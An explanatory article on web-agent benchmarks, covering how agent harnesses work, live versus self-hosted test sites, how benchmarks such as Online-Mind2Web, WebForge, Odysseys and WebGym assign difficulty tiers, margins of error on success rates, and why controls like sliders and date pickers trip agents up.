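# Difficulty tiers in web-agent benchmarks, and whether scores predict real web use

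## What is a web agent, and how is one tested?

A web agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that carries out tasks in a web browser. The user asks it in ordinary words to do something, such as find a flight or return a pair of shoes, and the agent opens pages, clicks, types and submits forms until it has an answer or has done the job. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, to compare web agents. The usual result is the success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes. Many benchmark makers also sort their tasks into difficulty tiers (easy, medium and hard, or numbered levels), by rules that vary between benchmarks. Someone thinking of using an agent wants to know whether a high success rate, or a good result in the hard tier, means that the agent will cope with the websites they visit. The answer depends on what the agent does during a test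 and how much of it the testers can observe.

### The loop

An agent starts with a goal and a web address. *WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) describes a repeating cycle in which software reads the page and the model decides on the next action. In Google's developer guide, *Computer Use*, the developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a click at a certain point. The program performs the click in a real browser, takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model.

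The program surrounding the model is called the harness, though some researchers call it a "scaffold". The model never controls the browser directly. In Google's version, the model outputs a point on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and the harness converts it to a position on the screen. On a screen 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the point (450, 120) becomes a click 648 pixels from the left edge and 108 from the top.

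A small task might be to find out when the nearest branch of a hardware chain closes on Sunday. The harness opens the chain's home page and sends the model a screenshot, in which a cookie notice covers half the page. The model outputs a click on "Accept", the harness performs it, and the next screenshot shows the page without the notice. On the second turn the model outputs a click on "Find a store", and on the third it has the harness type the user's postcode into a search box. The results list three branches. The model selects the first, whose page shows an address and a map but no hours, so the fifth action is a scroll. The next screenshot shows the timetable. The model returns "4 p.m." instead of an action, which ends the loop. Nothing in the loop checks the answer, so the attempt would have ended the same way if the model had picked the wrong branch or read the Saturday hours.

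He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, show a real run of this kind, in which an agent looks up an iPad cover on Apple's website and names the closest store that has it ready for pickup. They also write the loop down formally. At turn t the model M receives the context

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t, I),

where I is the instruction, each o is a view of the page and each a is an action. The model returns a_t = M(c_t), and the website, as the environment E, returns the next view, o_{t+1} = E(o_t, a_t). The context grows with every turn, and old pages can confuse the model. He and colleagues' harness therefore keeps only the three latest views, along with the full record of the model's actions and reasoning.

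Harnesses differ in what they show the model. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers three forms of the same page: a screenshot, the raw HTML, and the accessibility tree, a shorter text version that lists each relevant element with its role (link, button, text box) and its text. The harness from He and colleagues combines the visual and text approaches. It draws numbered boxes around the clickable elements in the screenshot, so the model can answer with a number instead of guessing coordinates.

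The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches its step limit. A step is one action in the browser, such as a click or a typed entry. He and colleagues allowed 15 steps, including failed actions that had to be retried. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on machine-generated websites, allows 50. These limits are hard to compare across harnesses. OpenAI's current developer guide recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs to operate the screen, and one program can contain several clicks or a loop. The guide's sample harness stops after 20 responses, which may cover far more than 20 steps.

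A model can also be wrong about when to stop. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task looked impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. Removing that instruction raised its success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%. A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and *WebPageBench* (2026) accordingly ranks 24 model-harness pairs.

### Four places to test an agent

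The oldest of the four common test settings is the small artificial page. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents work with low-level mouse and keyboard actions. It includes MiniWoB, a set of 100 tiny exercises such as clicking a certain link, dragging numbers into ascending order, or deleting a file in a mock terminal. The tester controls everything on the page and can tell exactly whether the agent performed the operation. These exercises don't test whether the agent could find the right button on a crowded page or know that it needed that button. Li and Waldo contrast an order to click the item labeled "Next" with a request to change privacy settings to "Friends Only", where the agent has to work out the clicks for itself. Scores on these exercises are now mainly of historical interest, since *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control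 Computers* (2022) reported human-level average performance on MiniWoB++, an extended version of the set.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses saved snapshots of real websites. Paid workers thought up tasks on 137 popular sites and carried them out while a tool recorded every action and saved every page. The 2,350 tasks average 7.3 actions each, on pages with an average of 1,135 elements, compared with 3.6 actions and 28 elements in MiniWoB++.

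At each recorded step, the agent receives the saved page and the correct list of actions up to that point, and it must name the element and the operation that the human annotator chose next. An early mistake therefore can't spoil a later step, though it could in real use. The best model in the first experiments got 52.0% of steps right on websites it had trained on, but it got every step right in only 5.2% of tasks. The score per task can be much lower than the score per step because a single wrong step fails the whole task. An agent with an independent 52% chance of getting each of seven steps right would get all seven right about once in a hundred attempts.

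Snapshot tests also count any unrecorded action as a failure, even if it would have led to the same goal on the real site, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. Testers cannot see how an agent recovers from a mistake, because the snapshots do not include the page the mistake would have led to. The recordings also become less accurate as websites change. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 of the Mind2Web tasks against the web two years later and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated recorded path.

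A self-hosted copy is an imitation of a website that the testers run themselves, and the agent can explore it freely. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues built a working online shop, a discussion forum modeled on Reddit, a code-hosting site and the back office of an online store, and added a map and a copy of Wikipedia. They filled these with data from their real counterparts and wrote 812 tasks. A script resets everything to the same starting state before the next attempt.

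Because the testers own the copy, they can check its data directly. In one task, the agent must post a question asking whether a car is necessary in New York. The checking program fetches the newest post, confirms that it is in the "nyc" forum and searches its text for the required words. The steps the agent took don't affect the result. On this benchmark, GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks in 2023, while five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample. Agents have since scored much higher, and *OpAgent* (2026) reports 71.6% as of January 2026.

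Copies of websites are few and tidy. As Yuan and colleagues point out, WebArena has no pop-ups, network delays or cookie dialogs like the one on the hardware chain's site, so an agent may seem more reliable on it than it is. *WebPageBench* adds that tests on copies check only the final state. An agent that changed the wrong setting and then changed it back would look the same as one that made no mistake. Zhou and colleagues let their checks inspect intermediate states, but the forum check reads only the last one.

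The fourth setting is the live site, where the agent uses a public website as ordinary visitors do. The WebVoyager benchmark, which He and colleagues published with an agent of the same name, has 643 tasks on 15 well-known sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. Here the agent does encounter pop-ups, floating ads and pages that changed overnight. The WebVoyager agent's first score was 59.1%.

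Testers cannot control live sites. They cannot reset Amazon or read its database. Flight prices change, and many tasks have more than one good answer, so He and colleagues could attach a stable reference answer to only 22.3% of their tasks. For the rest, a person or a second language model, called a judge, has to look at the screenshots and decide whether the agent succeeded. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) argues that the benchmark's definition of success is itself ambiguous. *TimeWarp* (2026) argues that results from live sites can never be fully reproducible, because the content changes unpredictably and sites use CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) and other defenses against bots.

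Live testing is also narrower than it sounds. He et al. excluded every site that requires a login or a CAPTCHA. *WebRetriever* (2026) finds that live benchmarks as a group still cover a limited number of websites, subjects and types of request.

### Read tasks and write tasks

A read task only finds information, such as a store's opening hours. A write task changes something on the site, for example by placing an order, sending an application or deleting a comment. WebArena contains both. "When was the last time I bought shampoo" is a read task, although the agent has to search a logged-in customer's order history to answer it. "Delete the reviews from the scammer Yoke" is a write task.

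The distinction matters for testing because a write task on a live site has real consequences. If an agent places a test order, somebody has to pay for it or cancel it. On a self-hosted copy, the testers can reset the shop. Many write tasks also require an account, and *WebHarbor* (2026) notes that live benchmarks rarely cover anything behind a login, though such tasks matter to everyday users. A success rate from live sites therefore probably reflects mostly read tasks.

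The evidence is mixed on whether writing is harder than finding information. Yuan and colleagues ran 14 model configurations on their 934 tasks. Average success was 56.9% for finding and analyzing information and 48.3% for consumer transactions such as filling a cart and checking out, but it was highest, at 57.2%, for creating and publishing content, which is also writing. They attribute the lower score on transactions to long chains of dependent steps, in which one mistake ruins every step after it. The students who tried WebArena did slightly worse at information-seeking (74.68%) than at the other tasks (81.32%), often because they misread the question or gave an incomplete answer.

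### How to read a percentage

A success rate comes from a limited number of tasks, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different figure. If an agent completes a share p of n tasks, and those tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of the result is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The usual margin of error is about twice that (1.96 times). In 95 of 100 such draws, the agent's score on the whole pool would lie within the margin.

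Xue and colleagues supply a good case. Their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, consists of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and in 2025 Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, completed 61% of them. The standard error is √(0.61 × 0.39/300), or 2.8 percentage points, which makes the margin about 5.5 points either way. Operator's rate on the larger pool could plausibly be 56% or 66%. (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* has since put that newer model at 92.8% on the same benchmark, a gain far beyond any such margin.)

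Scores within a single difficulty tier are less certain than overall scores because each tier has fewer tasks. The hard tier of Online-Mind2Web has 74. If an agent completes half of them, the margin of error is about 11 points, so its success rate on hard tasks in general might be anywhere from 39% to 61%. Two agents whose scores in that tier differ by ten points may well be equally good. Because both agents attempt the same tasks, testers can compare them more precisely by looking only at the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails.

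Human scores have a margin of error too. The students' 78.24% on WebArena is based on 170 tasks, so its margin is about 6 points. Their lead over GPT-4, which scored 14.41%, is far larger than that, but their lead over OpAgent, which scored 71.6%, could be due to chance even if OpAgent ran on all 812 tasks.

The margins are probably somewhat wider than the formula gives. Zhou and colleagues produced their 812 tasks by filling in the blanks of 241 templates, and an agent that can do one version of a task is more likely to manage another, so they provide less information than 812 unrelated tasks would. The formula also accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks. If the grader makes mistakes, or the whole pool is unlike anything users ask for, the score can be very inaccurate without the margin being any wider.

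## How do benchmarks decide that a task is easy, medium or hard?

Online-Mind2Web labels 74 tasks hard because a person needed at least 11 steps to do each of them. Other benchmarks use the number of stages in a plan, facts in an answer or websites involved, or how much of the procedure the user has written out. Two tasks labeled "hard" may therefore have little in common, and the same task can be easy on one benchmark and hard on another. All of these rules sort tasks by their features rather than by whether agents fail, so a label is a prediction of how hard the task will be for agents.

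### Counting a person's steps

Xue and colleagues use the simplest rule. They sort tasks by reference length, which is the number of steps a human annotator needed to complete the task. Tasks of up to 5 steps are easy, those of 6 to 10 are medium, and those of 11 or more are hard. This gives 83 easy, 143 medium and 74 hard tasks.

Reference length is the number of steps a person took to complete the task correctly. It doesn't measure how difficult each step was, and it depends on the website as well as the goal. Xue and colleagues point out that tasks with the same goal can differ a lot in complexity because of a site's design. Choosing a date a year ahead takes one step if the page has a text box, but more than a dozen if the user must click through a calendar month by month.

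The count does reflect a real difference between tasks, though. Xue and colleagues also tried a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer. On a sample of 100 tasks, it solved nearly half of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. Search engines seldom lead directly to the answer for longer tasks.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) sorts questions by the number of different tools the annotators used, such as a browser or a program for reading spreadsheets, as well as the number of steps. Its 466 questions are meant for general AI assistants, and many require web browsing. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and no more than 5 steps. Level 2 questions take roughly 5 to 10 steps and a combination of tools. Level 3 questions may take any number of steps and tools. One Level 1 question asks for the enrollment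 figure of a particular clinical trial on a US government website. A Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The assistant has to work out which astronaut group the astronaut who appears smaller belonged to, and then which member of that group spent the least time in space.

These limits are loose. Mialon and colleagues say that a question with fewer than 10 steps can still go into Level 3 if the web navigation is complex, so some of the labels are judgment calls. Later users have tended to treat the limits as fixed cutoffs. *ReThinker* (2026), which tests a reasoning system on the 103 text-only questions of GAIA's validation set, defines Level 1 as under 5 steps (39 questions), Level 2 as 5 to 10 steps (52 questions) and Level 3 as over 10 steps (12 questions). With so few questions in Level 3, a single answer changes the score for that level by more than 8 percentage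 points.

Step counts also don't measure how visually difficult a task is. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) has 910 tasks that require the agent to understand images, set on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site. Each task is rated separately for its actions and its visual demands, and the average of the two ratings gives the overall level. The action rating is easy for up to 3 actions, medium for 4 to 9 and hard for 10 or more. A two-click task that depends on a tiny detail in a photograph can therefore be rated medium overall, as can a long task with simple visual demands.

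*VideoWebArena* (2024), a benchmark in which the agent must watch a video before acting, uses the same action bands but reports the video rating separately. On the video rating, a task is easy if it requires finding one piece of information in fewer than three frames, and hard if it requires collecting more than three pieces from over half of the video.

Even under these similar rules, tasks near the boundaries between tiers can fall into different tiers. A four-step task is easy and a ten-step task is medium under the Online-Mind2Web rule, but they are medium and hard under VisualWebArena's action rating.

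### Counting stages and facts

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) also counts steps, but here a step is a stage in a written plan. The benchmark has 200 long tasks on live websites. An easy task has at most 5 planned steps and fewer than 3 web domains (roughly, separate websites). A medium task has 6 to 8 steps, or 4 or more domains. Hard tasks exceed both limits. There are 45 easy, 46 medium and 109 hard tasks.

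One planned step can take many clicks. In the first part of an easy Odysseys task about setting up a kitchen, the agent has to find a recipe for roasted Brussels sprouts that uses both Parmesan and balsamic vinegar, open its page and note the title, oven temperature and cooking time. It then has to check whether Le Creuset sells a certain pot in light green, and find a YouTube video about dishwasher installation. Jang and colleagues observed that agents completed almost no tasks within their first 15 or so browser steps, and they take that number to be the minimum for the simplest tasks. The hard tier of Online-Mind2Web begins at 11 steps. Agents may take more steps than a person would, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but many easy Odysseys tasks are probably longer than many hard ones in Online-Mind2Web.

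Jang and colleagues limit easy tasks to fewer than 3 domains in the paper but allow up to 3 on the project's website. The kitchen task fits the website's version better, since it involves a recipe site, Le Creuset and YouTube, besides the Google page where it starts. Neither version covers a task with ten planned steps on two websites. The labels also can't have come only from counting steps and domains. A language model wrote 80 of the 109 hard tasks under instructions to make them hard, and a sample prompt for other tasks specifies "6 steps, hard difficulty", although six steps would normally make a task medium.

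*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly a training collection of nearly 300,000 tasks, bases difficulty on the number of facts in a task's rubric rather than on clicks or stages. A rubric is a list of separately checkable requirements that a grader uses to judge an attempt. The language model GPT-4o writes each rubric from the task description. Tasks with 1–3 facts are easy, those with 4–6 are medium, and those with 7 or more are hard.

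In one example, the agent must find an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition. The rubric has two facts about eligibility (the date and the location), three about the pianist (name, prize and a link to the final performance) and four about the concert (date, city, venue and event page). The total of nine puts the task in the hard band.

The number of facts in a rubric also goes up when a user simply gives more detail. The supplement to *WebGym* includes a request for the recommended daily amount of food for a moderately active, 5 kg adult British Shorthair cat. The rubric contains five facts, so the task is medium. Four of them (the breed, age, weight and activity level) only repeat what the user has said, and the agent is looking for one number on one website. A request for the date of the next Baden Marathon has a single fact and counts as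 easy.

Bai and colleagues checked their bands against the length of agents' attempts. Easy tasks took 7.8 steps on average, medium ones 9.9 and hard ones 11.9. The averages rise in the expected order but are close together, and they exclude the longest attempts and any that ended without an answer. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues reserve the word "difficulty" for their own label and use "hardness" for whether a task is actually difficult. About 80% of the training tasks are in the easy band. In most of the training runs, the bands also set the step limit, which was 15 for easy tasks, 30 for medium ones and 45 for hard ones.

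### Giving the agent fewer instructions

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) makes tasks harder partly by giving the agent less information. The benchmark runs on ServiceNow, software that large companies use for internal work such as ordering equipment and handling support requests. Level 1 is an older benchmark, WorkArena, with 33 basic operations such as sorting a list or filling in a form with values that the user supplies. Level 2 chains such operations into 341 workflows. To set up a new employee, for instance, the agent creates a user account, orders a laptop from a catalog and assigns it to that person. Level 3 uses the same 341 workflows with vaguer instructions, so the two upper levels contain 682 tasks in total.

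One workflow is cleaning up a list of expenses. In the Level 2 version, the user names the page to open, gives the text to filter by and tells the agent to delete entries with duplicate descriptions, keeping one. In the Level 3 version, the user only asks the agent to complete "the following task". A ticket on the screen refers to an article in the company's knowledge base, and the article contains the rules for managing expenses. The agent must read the ticket, find the article, remember the rules and apply them.

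This design allows a cleaner comparison than the others. Levels 2 and 3 use the same workflow, so if an agent completes Level 2 but fails Level 3, the trouble probably lies in finding, remembering or applying the instructions. Length still plays some part, because Level 3 adds the steps of opening the ticket and the article. A difference in scores between Levels 1 and 2 is harder to attribute to one cause, because a workflow is longer than a single operation and often requires planning or arithmetic too.

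### Rating seven things at once

WebForge, the benchmark on machine-generated websites, has the most elaborate rule. Yuan and colleagues rate every task from 1 to 3 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump depth (page changes from start to finish) | Fewer than 3 | 3–5 | 6 or more |
| Jump breadth (most options to consider on one page) | Fewer than 3 | 3–5 | 6 or more |
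| Page interaction (actions on one page) | Simple clicks or a single field | 3–5, such as a form with several fields | 6 or more, such as a complex form |
| Visual complexity | Text is enough | One simple chart or image | Harder visual work, such as comparing two charts |
| Information complexity | Key facts stand out | The agent has to scan for them | Facts are buried in long documents |
| Reasoning and calculation | Direct lookup | Simple arithmetic or filtering | Several steps of reasoning, or optimization |
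| Risk | Nothing irreversible | Irreversible, with a clear confirmation | Irreversible, with no obvious warning |

The seven ratings determine the overall level. A Level 1 task has no 3s and at most two 2s. A Level 2 task has at least two 2s and at most one 3. A Level 3 task has at least two 3s and at least two 2s. Yuan and colleagues want the higher levels to require several abilities at once, so one extreme rating isn't enough.

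Taken literally, the rules overlap and leave gaps. A task with exactly two 2s and five 1s qualifies for both Level 1 and Level 2. Of the 3^7 = 2,187 possible sets of ratings, 568 (about a quarter) fit no level. One of these is a 3 on every dimension, which fails the Level 3 rule because it contains no 2s. The gaps matter less here than in a benchmark that sorts existing tasks, because a language model designs each task to match a level chosen in advance. But they do mean that the benchmark should contain no task that is trivial except for one very difficult chart.

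One Level 3 task is to book an estate for a wedding in May 2026. The user wants a date in one of the two cheaper price tiers, while the white roses are in full bloom, and on a Saturday if possible. The price tiers appear in a color-coded calendar and the flowering times in a separate chart. Only May 16 satisfies all three wishes. The agent must then book for 80 guests with premium catering and report the total, $11,440, which includes a 10% service fee. The task is rated 3 for jump depth (eight page changes), visual complexity and reasoning, and 2 for everything else. The planned solution has 17 steps, and the agent that checked whether the task was solvable needed 24.

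The finished benchmark has 301 tasks at Level 1, 340 at Level 2 and 293 at Level 3. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models, two of them both with and without screenshots. All 12 are older than the leading models of late 2026. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 86.4 | 82.1 | 58.0 | 75.9 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 85.7 | 74.7 | 48.1 | 69.9 |
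| Gemini-3-Flash | 82.4 | 73.5 | 44.0 | 67.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 84.4 | 73.8 | 39.2 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 82.4 | 68.2 | 28.7 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1 | 65.9 | 31.1 | 59.5 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, no screenshots | 80.1 | 61.8 | 34.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, no screenshots | 78.7 | 50.9 | 23.2 | 51.2 |
| GLM-4.7 (text only) | 76.4 | 49.4 | 24.2 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (text only) | 77.1 | 47.4 | 21.5 | 48.8 |
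| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.4 | 50.3 | 20.1 | 48.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 58.5 | 33.5 | 12.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 61.8 | 25.9 | 6.1 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 26.9 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 12.7 |
| Average | 73.9 | 54.8 | 28.1 | 52.6 |

Scores fall from left to right in every row, as Yuan and colleagues intended, but the drops come at different points. GPT-5-Nano loses 36 points between Levels 1 and 2, while Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest model, loses only 4, which could be due to chance in which tasks were chosen. For Gemini-3-Pro, only the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 clearly separates easier tasks from harder ones. Some individual tasks are also mislabeled. Fifteen of the Level 1 tasks were not completed by any model, although all 15 had passed the solvability check.

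The seven dimensions tend to rise together, which makes it harder to tell which one causes the drop. The correlation between jump depth and reasoning is 0.75, where 1 would mean that they always rank tasks in the same order. Tasks also get longer at higher levels, with Gemini-3-Pro averaging 12 browser actions on Level 1, 22 on Level 2 and 45 on Level 3. Much of the apparent effect of reasoning or crowded pages could therefore come from task length.

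### One errand under six rules

Suppose that a user asks an agent to book a dental check-up next week at a time when the user's online calendar is free. The calendar is already open and the user is logged in. A person might do it like this:

1. Move the calendar to next week.
2. Go to the dental practice's website.
3. Click "Book an appointment".
4. Choose "Check-up".
5. Move the list of open times to next week.
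6. Choose one of the five times shown, avoiding clashes with the calendar.
7. Type a name.
8. Type a phone number.
9. Type an email address.
10. Click "Review".
11. Click "Confirm".

Applying the rules by hand gives these results:

| Benchmark | What the rule counts | Result for the errand | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | A person's steps | 11 steps | Hard |
| Odysseys | Planned stages and domains | 3 stages (read the calendar, find a time, book it) on 2 domains | Easy |
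| WebGym | Facts in the rubric | 5 facts (right practice, check-up, next week, no clash, booking confirmed) | Medium |
| VisualWebArena | Actions and visual demands, averaged | 11 actions (hard), little to look at (easy) | Medium |
| WebForge | Seven ratings | One 3, four 2s, two 1s | Level 2 of 3 |
| WorkArena++ | Length and explicitness of instructions | A workflow with its steps written out, or left for the agent to find | Level 2 or Level 3 |

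The WebForge result comes from a 3 for jump depth, because the errand involves six page changes, and from several 2s. The 2s are for the five open times, the contact form, the comparison with the calendar, and the booking, which is irreversible but clearly confirmed.

The errand has no GAIA level because Mialon and colleagues don't require assistants to do anything on a website beyond clicking. They give booking a meeting as an example of what they leave out. They could include a question about which times next week are free in both places, which would probably be Level 1 because it would take only the errand's first five steps and one tool.

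Small changes to the website or the rubric can move the errand to a different tier, even when the user's request stays the same. If the practice has the patient's contact details on file, steps 7 to 9 disappear and the errand becomes medium by the Online-Mind2Web rule. If the practice offers six open times instead of five, jump breadth goes from 2 to 3 and the errand moves up to Level 3 in WebForge. If the model that writes the WebGym rubric counts the practice, the type of appointment and the week as one fact, the number of facts drops to three and the errand becomes easy.

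### Single clicks, forms and exploration

None of the six benchmarks in the table, nor GAIA, sorts tasks by the common scheme in which easy tasks are single clicks, medium tasks are forms spread over several pages, and hard tasks are open-ended exploration. WorkArena++ comes closest at the easy end because its Level 1 tasks are single operations, but these include filling in forms. Odysseys comes closest at the hard end, although its easy tasks involve far more than single clicks. One of its hard tasks is to compare ten banana bread recipes, pick the three most unusual, find related videos and combine the best ideas into a new recipe.

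Few tasks in any easy tier can be done with a single click. The artificial exercises in MiniWoB can, but an easy task in Online-Mind2Web can take five steps, and even strong models needed about a dozen actions for a typical Level 1 task in WebForge.

Forms appear in almost every tier. A one-page form with 12 fields, for which the user has supplied all the values, is hard under the Online-Mind2Web rule because every typed entry is a step. The same form would be Level 1 in WorkArena and a single stage of a plan under the Odysseys rule. In WebForge it would score 3 for page interaction and perhaps 1 for everything else, a combination that fits no level.

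The WebForge results suggest that whether long forms deserve a high difficulty label depends on the model. Gemini-3-Pro completed 84% of tasks with the lowest rating for page interaction and 65% of those with the highest, its smallest decline on any of the seven dimensions. Its completion rate fell more for visual complexity, from 91% to 56%. For GPT-5-Nano, page interaction produced the largest decline of any dimension, from 62% to 3%.

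Tasks that require exploration can be rated easy. A reference length may reflect only the direct route of an annotator who knew where to look, while an agent that doesn't know has to search. Rating tasks by the number of facts to find has the same weakness. Bai and colleagues describe a task that asks for the product code of one benchtop design on a manufacturer's website. A rubric for it would be short because there is only one fact to find, yet an untrained agent got stuck repeating the same action.

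A task can also be hard because it is long. One hard task in Odysseys is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game, transport, lodging and local food along the way. Much of it consists of repeating the same few searches 30 times, so the difficulty lies in keeping track of the whole job rather than in knowing where to look.

Some tasks are impossible to complete. VisualWebArena contains 46 of them, and WorkArena++ has 52 among its 341 workflows, for example because the user wants the agent to fill in a field that the form doesn't have. The agent should stop and explain the problem, which may take only a few clicks. The difficulty of these tasks can't be rated by the number of steps needed to complete them.

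## What do single-step tasks and multi-page forms demand?

The dental booking takes a person 11 actions, and a mistake in almost any of them can ruin the booking. Most are ordinary clicks and typing, which agents handle well. But agents fail about half the time or more on some controls that people operate in a second or two, and a long form gives them many chances to make a mistake that triggers no error message.

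### What one action involves

To carry out an action, an agent has to find the right element on the page, aim at it, choose what to do with it and notice whether that worked. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which any of these steps can fail. The page has three small, similar-looking tables, Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter the Invoices table to show late payments in euros and then click that table's "Apply" button.

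An agent can easily set the right filters in the wrong table. Finding an element also gets harder as the page gets longer. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) measured pages in ServiceNow, the office software used in the benchmark. The HTML of a single page ranged from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), even after basic cleaning.

Models have trouble aiming mainly when the harness doesn't number the elements, because they then have to give coordinates, and a small error can land on the neighboring element. In one of Guan and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5 mini had to drag a role named "Editor" from one list to another. It grabbed the row above and moved "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" too, but never put "Admin" back.

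The strongest models can now locate most targets in static screenshots. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this skill on screenshots of professional software, where targets fill less than 0.1% of the screen on average. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model located 87.3% of these targets without tools for enlarging the image.

An agent can find the right element and still fail by using the wrong action on it. A table cell may need a double click before it accepts text, and a slider may respond to dragging, the arrow keys or both. In editable tables, Guan and colleagues saw agents pick the correct row but then fail to open it for editing or fail to save the change.

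The agent must then check the next screenshot. In the Invoices task, the chosen filters are already visible before the agent clicks "Apply", so the task can look finished even though the table hasn't changed. In another task, GPT-5.4 mini had to arrange cards on a board in a given order. It misread the order, concluded that the board was already correct, and spent all 20 of its steps repeating that the task was complete.

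### Why sliders and date pickers cause trouble

A person dragging a slider watches the number change and stops at the right value, but an agent usually works from a single screenshot. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent chooses where the drag will end before starting it and sees the resulting value only after letting go. A small error in the endpoint therefore causes an error in the value.

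In one of Guan and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to drag a bar showing a server's load to 42%. The bar was about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel was worth about one percentage point. GPT-5.4 mini found the correct bar at once, but its drags kept missing the value. It made smaller and smaller corrections and ran out of steps with the bar at about 28%. Better planning wouldn't have helped, because the task called for only one drag.

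Date pickers cause a different problem. The calendar typically exists only while it is open, so the agent has to open it, move to the right month, choose a day or a pair of days, sometimes set a time, and confirm. A click outside the calendar may close it and discard the selection. The procedure also varies from site to site, so an agent can correctly plan to choose May 16 without knowing whether the calendar needs a typed date, a click or a separate "OK" button.

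Pham-Dinh and colleagues noticed that agents that set a slider to the exact value often did so by pressing the arrow keys or typing the number instead of dragging. These methods work only if the website's developers supported them.

### Testing one component at a time

When an agent fails to book a trip, it may have planned poorly, forgotten a date or mishandled a calendar. Guan and colleagues therefore created short tasks that each focus on a single component, one of the ready-made controls from which developers assemble web pages. The 2,910 tasks cover 97 types of component, including buttons, sliders and date pickers, with 30 tasks for each type. Language models wrote the tasks and built the pages, mostly from three widely used component libraries.

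A person then did every task twice, and Guan and colleagues kept the shorter recording as a reference. These recordings average 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds, but the agents get up to 20 steps. A program checks the final state of the component, and a selection counts only after the agent clicks any "Apply" or "Save" button that the task requires.

The model that wrote the tasks assigned each one a difficulty tier, from L0 to L3, before the pages existed. It also rated each task on seven features, such as the precision required and the number of similar options. Because a finished page can be easier or harder than its description, Guan and colleagues replayed the human recordings and measured features of the finished pages, such as target size and spacing.

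The table gives average success rates for six models by planned tier, with four ways of showing the page to the model. Browser Use is a separate open-source harness that gives the model more information about the page and lets it take up to four actions per step, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

| Tier | Tasks | Screenshot only | Screenshot with numbered boxes | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Browser Use |
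|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 789 | 83.0% | 85.9% | 87.7% | 92.8% |
| L1 | 1,050 | 69.8% | 75.1% | 82.0% | 87.6% |
| L2 | 818 | 57.6% | 66.4% | 77.4% | 84.3% |
| L3 | 253 | 49.5% | 59.4% | 71.4% | 80.4% |

Success falls from tier to tier in every column, most steeply when the model has only a screenshot. Of the seven features, required precision best predicts failure, with a correlation of 0.44. The risk of confusing similar controls, which makes the Invoices task hard, has a correlation of only 0.09.

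A rule based on reference length would have missed most of this. A person needs 10 or fewer steps for 97.8% of the tasks, so hardly any of them would be hard under the Online-Mind2Web rule. Some of the worst results come from the shortest tasks, as these examples show:

| Component | A person's average steps | Agents' average success |
|---|---|---|
| Table columns with adjustable widths | 1.7 | 24.4% |
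| Bar that divides two panes of a window | 1.3 | 38.3% |
| Slider with a lower and an upper limit | 1.9 | 39.9% |
| Text editor with formatting buttons | 4.9 | 40.7% |
| Picker for a range of dates and times | 10.5 | 48.9% |
| Board with cards to drag between columns | 1.4 | 52.1% |

Nine types of component take a person two steps or fewer, yet agents succeed on each less than 60% of the time. Guan and colleagues found no type that was hard for people and easy for agents. Buttons, links, tabs and similar controls are easy for both, with an average success rate of 91.6%.

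The averages combine very different set-ups. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of all tasks with the accessibility tree and 48.9% with screenshots alone. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with screenshots alone (83.8%) than with the tree (81.5%). Browser Use had the highest overall scores but did worst at dragging, because it works largely through the page's code and can't properly reproduce a drag across the screen. Moderate clutter on the page lowered success by 14.3 points with screenshots alone, but by only 0.2 points with the accessibility tree.

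Guan and colleagues sorted 8,864 failed attempts by cause. In about 20%, the agent set a slider inaccurately. In another 20%, it lost a temporary state such as an open menu, and in 12% it didn't confirm the change. These shares are rough. The sorting program assumed a default cause based on the component, so it counted a failed slider task as an accuracy problem unless there were signs of another cause in the record. When a second language model reviewed 20 detailed case studies, it changed the category of five. More than half of the failed attempts ended with the agent repeating the same action, usually because it was stuck on something else.

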